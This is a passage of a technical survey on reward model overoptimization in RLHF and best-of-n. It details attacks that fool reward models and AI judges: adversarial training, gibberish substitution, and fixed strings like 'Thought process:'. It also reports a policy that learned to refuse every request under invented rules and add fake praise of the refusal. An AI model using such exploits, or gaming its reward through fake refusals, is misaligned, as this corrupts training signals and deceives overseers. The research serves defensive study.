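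Even a well-designed study would have to decide what counts as an equal query budget for the two methods. Reinforcement learning calls the reward model only during training, while best-of-$n$ calls it $n$ times for every prompt it answers. The 256,000 calls in InstructGPT's run would be enough for best-of-16 on 16,000 prompts, or for best-of-1,000 on 256 prompts.

The closest available comparison uses an image generator. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The reward came from an automatic checker that detects objects, colors and positions in an image and compares them with the prompt. Bhatnagar measured how many images best-of-n must draw from the original model to match the accuracy of one image from the trained model.

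In one test, the checker that had supplied the training reward also picked the best of 16 images. The picked image was correct for 43.2% of prompts, compared with 54.6% for a single image from the trained model, and best-of-n still scored lower with 32 images. In another task, which required legible text inside the image, best-of-n used the same kind of reward as the trained model and matched that model's performance with about six images.

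These averages combine prompts with very different results. When a prompt did not say where objects should go, people found a correct image among the original model's first three about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. When the prompt specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, they found a correct image among eight for only 52% of prompts, while the trained model got 92% right with one image. One person looked through the original model's images for each prompt in sequence, which may have favored that model, but the gap on positions is too large for this to explain.

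Reinforcement learning also solved some prompts that sampling from the original model rarely solved. With up to 128 tries at each of the 398 prompts, the trained model solved 20 that the original model did not, and the original model solved three that the trained model did not. Bhatnagar then gave the original model 1,024 tries at the 20 prompts, and it solved ten. For those ten, training had made a rare success common, much as theory would suggest.

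Bhatnagar compares computing time, not the number of reward calls. Best-of-16 takes about 16 times as long per prompt as drawing one image. At that rate, 1,000 GPU-hours of training save an equal amount of computing time after about 134,000 prompts.

The gap can be far larger. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), which studies language models that write code to draw pictures, estimates that an early training checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million samples to match later ones. It cites earlier work in mathematics that found 100 to 1,000 samples enough. The first estimate extrapolates from straight lines fitted to the data, so it may be well off. Still, the number of samples needed to match reinforcement learning clearly depends on the task.

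A reward call can also be more useful to one method than to the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. The same model can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning, which also depends on the size of the score differences. If its scores are nearly equal, the policy may learn from it very slowly.

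The theoretical analysis in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) counts reward queries directly. It shows that trying several responses per round can reduce the number of queries that training needs, but that number still grows exponentially beyond a level of accuracy set by the original model. The analysis concerns finding a correct answer, so it does not show how many queries a policy needs to exploit a faulty reward model.

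### Labels, policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A proxy that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being better has a loss of 0.693, and after 2,000 labels the average loss was still 0.686. New labels helped more than further training on the old ones. Four passes through the same 2,000 labels reduced the loss only to 0.684, with no improvement in gold reward, while one pass through 8,000 different labels reduced it to 0.655.

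Above this threshold, more labels raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not change with the number of labels in any simple way. Aouad and colleagues later proposed their square-root-of-logarithm law to describe this relationship. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer labels to pass the threshold. That contradicted other results within OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues suspect it may be a quirk of their setup.

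In a test of two policy sizes, the policy with 6 billion parameters began with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This suggests that the larger policy did not find the proxy's weaknesses sooner, although one might expect it to. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later experiments with other methods found clear effects of size.

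Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not change the gold reward that policies reached at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. It did raise the proxy score at each divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

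The curves may also fail to hold for models that can manipulate a reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 policies were too weak to do this. Later experiments of this kind have not tested the curves on models that can, because they also mostly use small models.

### Best-of-n experiments from 2026

If best-of-n fails because it selects strange responses that the reward model overrates, a penalty for strangeness should help. Yu and colleagues tested this in April 2026. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the policy. The network predicts poorly when a response is unlike those it trained on, so its error $a(y)$ serves as a measure of strangeness. Best-of-n then picks the response with the highest value of

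$$r(y) - \lambda\, a(y)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no new human labels, but computing the penalty takes roughly as much computation as the reward score itself. The policy was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and true quality was simply whether its answer was correct. The table gives the peak accuracy followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

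| Selection rule | Grade-school math | Harder math | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues trained the penalty network only on grade-school math, so the other columns show how well it transfers. It transferred well, but in both of those columns the penalty worked best without the reward model, so adding the reward model's score apparently makes results worse on such tasks. The method also has no obvious defense against an exploit that looks ordinary.

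Another approach is to find out in advance whether a large $n$ is risky. Gui and colleagues proposed a warning signal in October 2026 that looks only at the highest-scoring responses. If $Q(u)$ is again the average true quality of responses at rank $u$, and $\mu$ is the average over all responses, the signal is

$$T_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \left(Q(u)-\mu\right)du$$

A negative value means the responses ranked above $\tau$ are worse than average. At 64 samples, about half of the responses that best-of-n picks come from the top 1%.

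Gui and colleagues had four reward models score 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. When one of the reward models saw the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at four samples and fell 6 points by 256. Accuracy did not decline significantly when the model also saw the questions. Hiding the questions also moved the top-scoring 1% of answers from 5.4 points above average in quality to 3.1 points below. The decline in accuracy almost vanished when the researchers kept the usual input format and masked the question's text, so the unfamiliar format probably did more harm than the missing information.

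Gui and colleagues also tested the signal on public data. They computed it on half the data and, where it was negative, capped $n$ at the value that had worked best on that half, then tested the cap on the other half. The signal was about as good as an ordinary measure of ranking accuracy at predicting where a cap would help, so its advantage is modest. Computing the signal also requires responses of known quality.

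Best-of-n can also fail outside language. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simulated robot whose policy turns camera images and instructions into movements. At each decision, the policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted each sequence's result and scored it for safety and progress. The robot carried out five steps of the best sequence before choosing again, so one attempt at a task could involve 40 decisions and 3,000 scores.

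The researchers added known errors to the scoring simulator, such as noise of about 10 centimeters in the positions of objects, but left the robot's actual environment unchanged. Averaged over 60 task settings, going from one candidate to 75 still raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the scores were accurate. The share of attempts with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% with accurate scores. The errors thus removed about half of the improvement in safe completion and most of the improvement in safety.

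Results on some tasks got worse as the number of candidates rose. In one group of tasks involving simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. In a task where the robot hands over a soda, it fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues selected these cases because they showed the problem clearly, and the soda result is based on ten attempts at each setting.

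Better evidence comes from a test that applied the selection rule to the same saved situations with different numbers of candidates. The test excluded every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, but the number of unsafe actions selected still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A filter that relies on the faulty simulator can't remove these actions, because the simulator predicts that they are safe.

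Khattar and colleagues also tried soft best-of-n, which chooses at random among the candidates but favors those with high scores. Khalaf and colleagues recommend this method for language models to guard against overrated responses. In Khattar and colleagues' tests, it raised safe completion by about 4 points when the simulator misjudged how strongly the robot's arm would respond, but by only about 1 point when object positions were noisy.

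### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Overoptimization can occur even when the policy makes no reward calls at all. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on human labels without first fitting a reward model. The best-known one is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

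$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Any policy therefore implies a reward for each response. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $Z$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The probability that a judge prefers A to B becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h}}, \qquad h = \beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}$$

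Training adjusts the policy itself so that this formula predicts the labels. In the standard version, the policy generates no responses during training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters under seven strengths of KL penalty. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and used the models' win rates in place of gold reward.

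As the divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell under all three methods. When the penalty was weak, models often performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the fit of the reinforcement learning curve is weak evidence that direct alignment and reinforcement learning fail for the same reason.

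Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss function for leaving too much undetermined. If the chosen and rejected responses both become half as probable, $h$ and the loss stay the same. The lost probability can go to responses that nobody has compared. In their experiments, the chosen responses did become less probable during training. Win rates rose at first as this happened, so the decline in probability isn't harmful in itself, but past a certain point win rates fell.

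The smallest model overoptimized the most and did so almost immediately. Its implied reward also depended more on length than the larger models' did. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, was less prone to overoptimization than the other methods. The accuracy of a model's implied reward in predicting the labels was a poor indicator of the quality of its summaries.

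Other versions of DPO do query a judge during training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), policies wrote two new stories for each prompt at every step. An AI judge compared the stories in both orders, and DPO used its verdicts as labels. With 192 prompts per step, a run of 460 steps made about 177,000 calls to the judge. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, supplied the smaller judges' training labels and the gold ratings.

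Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on stories written by people. But when policies were trained against them, the judges that answered immediately gave better results in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, training against a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses evidently doesn't reliably predict how well it withstands optimization. The experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning itself caused the worse results, since the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

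Larger policies declined sooner when a reasoning judge supplied the labels. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, after about 50,000 judge calls, and the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, after about 123,000. The smaller policies were still near their best at the end of training.

This seems to contradict both Gao and colleagues, who found little effect of policy size, and Rafailov and colleagues, who found small models the most vulnerable. Part of the disagreement may arise because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues by training step, and policies of different sizes can drift at different speeds. The training methods and judges also differed, so it is unclear whether a more capable policy needs fewer queries to exploit its judge.

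### What a simulated rater cannot show

The gold reward is itself the output of a flawed model. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 samples, it returned an explanation of how potholes damage vehicles, which scored higher, at 0.55.

The gold model's errors are most likely where they matter most, because as a policy moves away from the original model, its responses become less like those that people judged when OpenAI trained the gold model. The gold model and the proxies are also all GPT-3 models, so they may share mistakes that a policy can exploit without lowering its gold reward. Experiments of this kind may therefore underestimate overoptimization.

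Raychev and colleagues found signs of this in their results. In one setting, 94% of the stories written by a policy at its peak gold rating began with the same line. Their gold judge had been trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, whose openings vary. When a different AI judge compared policies from the two kinds of training, it preferred those trained by the immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

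The choice of judge can change which optimization method seems better. In Bhatnagar's image study, human raters put best-of-16 5.5 points behind a single image from the trained model. An automatic judge similar to the training reward rejected more of the original model's correct images, and so put best-of-16 10.8 points behind. A judge similar to the model that had picked the best-of-16 images put best-of-16 0.5 points ahead. This judge accepted 35% of the wrong images that best-of-16 selected, but only 19% of the trained model's wrong images.

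Gao and colleagues' simulated labels were also less noisy than real ones. The gold model's labels were always consistent, whereas InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. More importantly, the setup leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want. If labelers tend to choose answers that merely look right, a gold model trained on their choices will also score such answers highly, and the gold score will keep rising as a policy produces more of them.

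## Deliberate attacks on reward models and AI judges

Unlike a game adversary, an ordinary RLHF policy is not rewarded for making its target fail. Adv-RM, the method Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) present in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trains a language model with reinforcement learning to find responses that a frozen reward model overrates.

### How Adv-RM works

The rules of Go determine whether the victim lost, but no rule determines whether a response is bad. Adv-RM uses a second reward model as a rough substitute. Let $R_1$ be the target's score for a response and $R_2$ the second model's score, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversary's reward is

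$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ is the average score that the target gives the initial model's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that missing the threshold is always worse than meeting it. The adversary does well only if it writes a response that the target rates above average and the second model rates very low.

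Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. A high value keeps the adversary from learning to produce good responses that the target simply scores higher than the second model does. Suppose response A scores 8 from the target and 3 from the second model, while response B scores 1 and −3. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward is 5 for A and 4 for B, so training favors A, which both models score above zero. With $\lambda = 10$, the reward is −22 for A and 31 for B, so training favors B.

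The adversary needs two scores for each response it writes, but no weights or gradients. So it has the same access as an ordinary RLHF policy, plus one extra score per response.

In the synthetic experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward and the labels. Bukharin and colleagues trained two smaller reward models on these labels, one as the target and one as the second model. The two differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data.

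By the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if it produces a pair of responses that the target ranks in one order and the gold model ranks in the other. Two similar responses can meet this criterion by chance, so there is also a strict one. The target must score the adversarial response above the initial model's average, and its gold score must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average. (Bukharin and colleagues call this the bottom 5%, but in a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5%.)

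The table gives success rates over 128 prompts.

| Method | Standard, training prompts | Standard, test prompts | Strict, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, run too long | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 10% | 19% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bukharin and colleagues trained the ordinary policy for 150 steps, though it did best after 50. At 150 steps, many of its responses were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. The researchers don't say how many steps the adversary took, but its training lasted 12 hours on 16 GPUs, about as long as an ordinary policy's. With similar access and a similar budget, changing the objective made far more difference than tripling the number of steps.

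The comparison with the two text-editing attacks is less informative. Each made 50 attempts per prompt (100 for synonyms, according to the appendix), while Adv-RM made only four but had already used many queries in training. Fifty attempts is also few for this kind of attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, test 256 edited versions of a response at each step for up to 512 steps, which is up to about 131,000 scores per response. They warn that smaller budgets can make models look more robust than they are.

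### Does the second reward model explain the result?

Adv-RM may have won because it had access to $R_2$, which an ordinary policy does not. In the synthetic experiment, $R_2$ had learned from the same labels as the target, so it contained no extra judgments of quality. But comparing the two models does reveal which parts of the target's score are accidents of training.

Bukharin and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, which helps to separate the two explanations. By the strict criterion, the full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts. With the same access but equal weights on the two scores, it succeeded on only 16%, and ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded on 3%. The second score therefore helped only a little until it had enough weight in the objective. Without the threshold, success fell to zero, presumably because the adversary then wrote responses that the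 target also scored low.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct answer, using an attack with no second model. The attack trains a policy on the target's score alone, the same feedback that RLHF provides. The policy writes ordinary tokens, but a fixed random substitution turns each one into a different token before the text reaches the target, so the target always receives gibberish. Training then finds the gibberish that scores highest, using 512 scores per step and no KL penalty.

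The main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series that ranked first on a public benchmark. After training, all 800 test responses outscored an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 to the same prompt. Before training, 1.1% did, and completely random tokens never did. 93% of responses succeeded against another Skywork reward model, built on a Qwen model.

In a variant of the attack with a different substitution, the exploit depended on response length. When Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut the responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7, below GPT-5's average of 17.5. A search restricted to shorter text could have missed the exploit.

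Kwa and colleagues had argued that RLHF would be unlikely to reach text that the original model almost never writes. The gibberish attack is consistent with this, because the substitution makes such text common from the start and nothing penalizes it. The attack also shows that a single score per response is enough to find severe errors in a reward model.

The objection is still partly right. An attacker needs some way to ensure that high-scoring responses are bad, and an ordinary policy has none. Adv-RM uses the second model for this, and the gibberish attack uses the substitution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the true answer, in a setup even closer to a game. A generator corrupts correct steps of reasoning, and its reward depends both on whether the new step is wrong and on whether the reward model accepts it.

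Human labels can serve the same purpose. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) swap the chosen and rejected responses in a preference dataset and train a policy on the result, so that it tends to write bad responses. As the policy writes, they choose among its most likely next tokens, favoring those that the target reward model scores highly. This found overrated responses about as well as simpler methods did. The reverse procedure clearly beat those methods at finding good responses that the target underrates, which are errors that ordinary RLHF can't reveal.

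### Attacks on leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that were among the best on a public benchmark at the time. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced which response, judged 50 pairs per method. Two language models also judged the attacks, and their preferences counted only if swapping the order of the responses didn't change them.

| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Ordinary reinforcement learning, human judges |
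|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each model had different weaknesses. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one rewarded text without punctuation. People easily recognize all three as bad, but Llama 405B often failed to penalize the attacks on the smaller Nemotron model. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial responses can fool the judges as well as the target.

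These results are weaker evidence about the objective than the synthetic experiment, because the second model was now a different reward model, which may have learned things about quality that the target hadn't. It was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron for two of the targets and an in-house model for the third.

Attacks found on one target transferred weakly at best, and not at all between the two Nemotron models. Attackers who can't query a target can still try tricks known to work elsewhere. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with up to 20 billion parameters, on fixed pairs of a good response and one that uses a known trick. The models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average. When the trick was to strip the hedges from an answer, one model scored the good response higher only 21% of the time. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones.

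### Retraining the reward model

Developers can train a reward model on the responses that fooled it. Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an above-average ordinary response and marked the ordinary one as better. They needed no new human labels, because the attack was reliable enough that they could assume its responses were bad. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again.

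After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. In RLHF on real preference data, policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Peak quality rose only slightly in the synthetic experiment, so the main benefit was that developers could train longer before quality fell. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF.

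Two rounds seem few when Go programs remained beatable after nine, but the attacker had limits that the Go adversary didn't. A response counted as bad only if the second model gave it a low score, so the attacker wasn't rewarded for finding responses that both models overrated. Its responses were also not very diverse, and Bukharin and colleagues think this is why adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse.

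When an attack fails, it shows only that this search, with its particular objective, starting model and budget, found nothing. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, though not that an ordinary policy would find it. Tamber and colleagues report that training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against others, and point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their retrained models against standard attacks. The longer RLHF runs are therefore better evidence of robustness than the failed third attack, because they used an optimizer that the retraining did not target directly.

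### More access can find less

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of how misleading a failed attack can be. The researchers studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the complete response. The Skywork models they tested estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the researchers used the score at the last step. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, so they used the lowest score of any step.

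The simplest attack needed no access to the target. OpenAI's GPT-4o edited existing solutions, and the researchers scored each version. Rewording a solution changed its score by about 0.01 or 0.02 on average. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score from the Qwen model by 0.78, but the score from a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model by only 0.15.

The researchers also ran a white-box attack, which used the target's gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. It ran for 1,000 iterations on eight solutions to problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the process reward models' scores, using ordinary reinforcement learning without access to those models' gradients.

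| Target | Score before and after the white-box attack | Score after reinforcement learning | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24, 0.95 | Above 0.8 | 3% to 4% at best |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.29, 0.35 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.66, 0.44 | 1.0 | 0% |

In the white-box attack on the smaller Skywork model, the same tokens also raised the average score on eight new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The attack lowered scores from the Qwen model, but reinforcement learning defeated that model within 100 steps, so someone who had run only the white-box attack might have wrongly concluded that it was robust. The policy learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mistakes because it contained no mathematics.

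The policy's freedom to choose the whole response turned out to be more useful than the white-box attack's access to the weights. The attack could only add tokens to a solution that already contained an error, while the policy could leave out the solution altogether.

The low accuracy overstates the damage, because a model this small can solve very few AIME problems anyway. Rewording the trained policy's solutions while keeping their mathematical content gives a better measure. For the smaller Skywork model, training had raised the average score on new problems from 0.25 to 0.64, and rewording lowered it to 0.47. About 43% of the gain therefore came from style. The rest didn't necessarily come from better reasoning, since a reworded solution can still contain elaborate but wrong mathematics.

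### Fixed strings that fool AI judges

An almost identical exploit works on AI judges that are given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered it when a training run collapsed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, was meant to reward responses that matched a reference answer. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge accepted.

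The researchers then tried ten short strings, including a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in several languages, on a range of judges. They used 18,252 questions from five test sets, so testing one judge took about 183,000 verdicts. An attacker who already knows the strings needs only one query per answer.

Averaged over all strings and test sets, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters accepted 81% of these empty answers and the Qwen judge accepted 67%. The rates were 15% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6% for OpenAI's o1. An attacker would do better than these averages by choosing the best string. On one set of mathematics problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space 58% of the time. (These judges date from 2024 and 2025.)

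Part of the problem seems to be that the judge is given the question. When Zhao and colleagues removed it and left only the response and the reference answer, the Qwen judge's error rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 88% to zero. A judge that is given the question may answer it itself, match its own answer to the reference and overlook the empty response. Removing the question also cut the error rate on the two test sets that go beyond mathematics, from 51% to 5% on one but only from 62% to 50% on the other.

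Retraining also worked well against these strings. Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labeled these sentences as wrong. After training on them and 160,000 ordinary examples, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten strings only 0.1% of the time.

New strings partly overcame this defense. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searched for them automatically by following a judge's most likely next words. This requires the judge's output probabilities but not its weights. Strings found on other models fooled the retrained judge on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the test set.

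Against six general-purpose judges, the new strings succeeded on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and test set. The ten old strings averaged between 54% and 97%, depending on the test set. But a question counts as a success if any string works, and one of the new collections had 936 strings, so much of the advantage may come from extra attempts. The new strings were also much less effective when they followed a wrong solution instead of replacing it, and in that test they never succeeded against the retrained judge.

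Li and colleagues then tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning would find such exploits without being shown the strings. They trained policies against a Qwen judge with 30 billion parameters, using ten random seeds on each of two mathematics datasets. Five of the ten runs on one dataset and three of the ten on the other collapsed into exploiting the judge. After they retrained the judge on the strings they had found, none of 20 runs did. Runs against the original judge often ended differently despite having the same access and budget, so one clean training run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

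### When ordinary training finds an adversarial strategy

A policy with an ordinary objective can also learn an elaborate attack if it trains for long enough. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against judges that write out their reasoning before scoring. The judges had learned from the scores and written reasoning of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also supplied the gold scores.

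The policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read one policy's responses, they found that it had started to refuse every request, invent a rule that prohibited the request, and add a fake end-of-response marker followed by a note praising the refusal. All of the more than 100 examples they inspected used this strategy. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn about it did not help.

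The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge that wasn't used in training. The policy scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from another model. This policy was trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same small model that Bukharin and colleagues used. Policies trained from two other models scored much lower on the benchmark.

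This result qualifies the lesson from Adv-RM that the objective matters far more than the number of steps. The full run had 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024 and eight responses per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, that is 9.8 million responses. On the same assumption, the ordinary policy that Bukharin and colleagues ran for 150 steps generated 38,400. Tripling a small budget made little difference, but with 256 times as many responses as the 150-step run, an ordinary objective was enough to produce an attack that looked deliberate.

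The judge's training also affected which attacks the policy found. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the larger model's written reasoning, policies learned to fool only the judge they trained against, and the policies' gold scores fell. Copying the larger model's reasoning may have given the smaller judge some of the same weaknesses. Adv-RM would probably have missed the fake refusals if its two scores had come from the smaller judge and gpt-oss-120b, because both models rated them highly.

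## Evidence from human feedback: few labels, retrained reward models and misled raters

Between rounds of RLHF, developers can collect human comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model on these new labels. A trick that got a high score in one round may then get a low score in the next.

In an early example of RLHF, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players in a continuous loop. The policy learned from predicted rewards, people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the software kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

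Labels were already scarce in 2017, when OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reported that a robot had learned to do backflips from about 900 labels, which took a person less than an hour to provide. Meanwhile, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. Each label covers two clips, so the rater watched at most an hour of footage, or roughly 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model had to score the rest.

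### What repeated rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict how much retraining should help. Suppose a policy moves a total distance $d$ from the original model, where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. It does so in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model. One round covers $d/k$ and gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, so $k$ rounds gain

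$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Compared with a single round over the same distance, this adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward.

The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, so each new reward model has to be as reliable for the current policy as the first one was for the original. It also assumes that distances add up across rounds. Divergence is the square of distance, so four rounds of 1.25 nats each take the policy about 20 nats from its starting point, rather than the 5 nats that adding the divergences would give.

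With the made-up values from earlier, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward in a single round peaks at 0.9, at a distance of 4.5. Covering the same distance in four rounds adds $0.2 \times 4.5 \times \log 4$, or about 1.2, for a total of 2.1. If each round instead continued to its own peak, the total would be 3.6, at a divergence of about 320 nats.

The formula can't hold for very large $k$, because it predicts that the gain at a fixed distance grows without limit as the rounds get shorter. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down below some minimum distance per round. They also pointed out that retraining doesn't reduce the losses reflected in $\alpha$, such as those from ordinary noise in the reward model's scores.

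### Four rounds with simulated labels

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better answer. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on these labels and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. If a step is one update on 32 responses, and each response is used in four updates, each round requires about 48,000 calls to the proxy, or 48 per new label.

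The extra rounds greatly improved gold scores. First-round policies had negative scores beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, but by the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at high divergence. Reward models trained on the pooled labels from all rounds gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

Pooling gave the fourth reward model 4,000 labels instead of 1,000, which explains only part of the improvement. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 labels also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Labels on an optimized policy's responses were evidently more useful than the same number of labels on the original model's responses.

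The gains shrank after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimization after four. Averaging the reward models from all rounds did no better than using the latest one, at least with small reward models. When the reward models had 160 million parameters, combining them worked almost as well as pooling the labels.

Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice, because it discards any bad behavior learned in earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover once they had overoptimized, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

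Gao and colleagues' formula describes carrying on, and it implies that a round that goes too far loses gold reward and that further such rounds add to the loss. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 steps, long enough to overoptimize, so this result may not be the failed prediction it looks like. The formula may still work for developers who stop each round early, but this experiment doesn't test that.

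It is also unclear whether the loop would settle. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on the outputs of the policy it produced would leave it unchanged. The convergence proof they cite requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, and PPO doesn't guarantee this. In Go, KataGo was still vulnerable to new versions of the ring attack after nine rounds of retraining.

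One gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the results don't measure the labeler's mistakes.

### Choosing which responses to label

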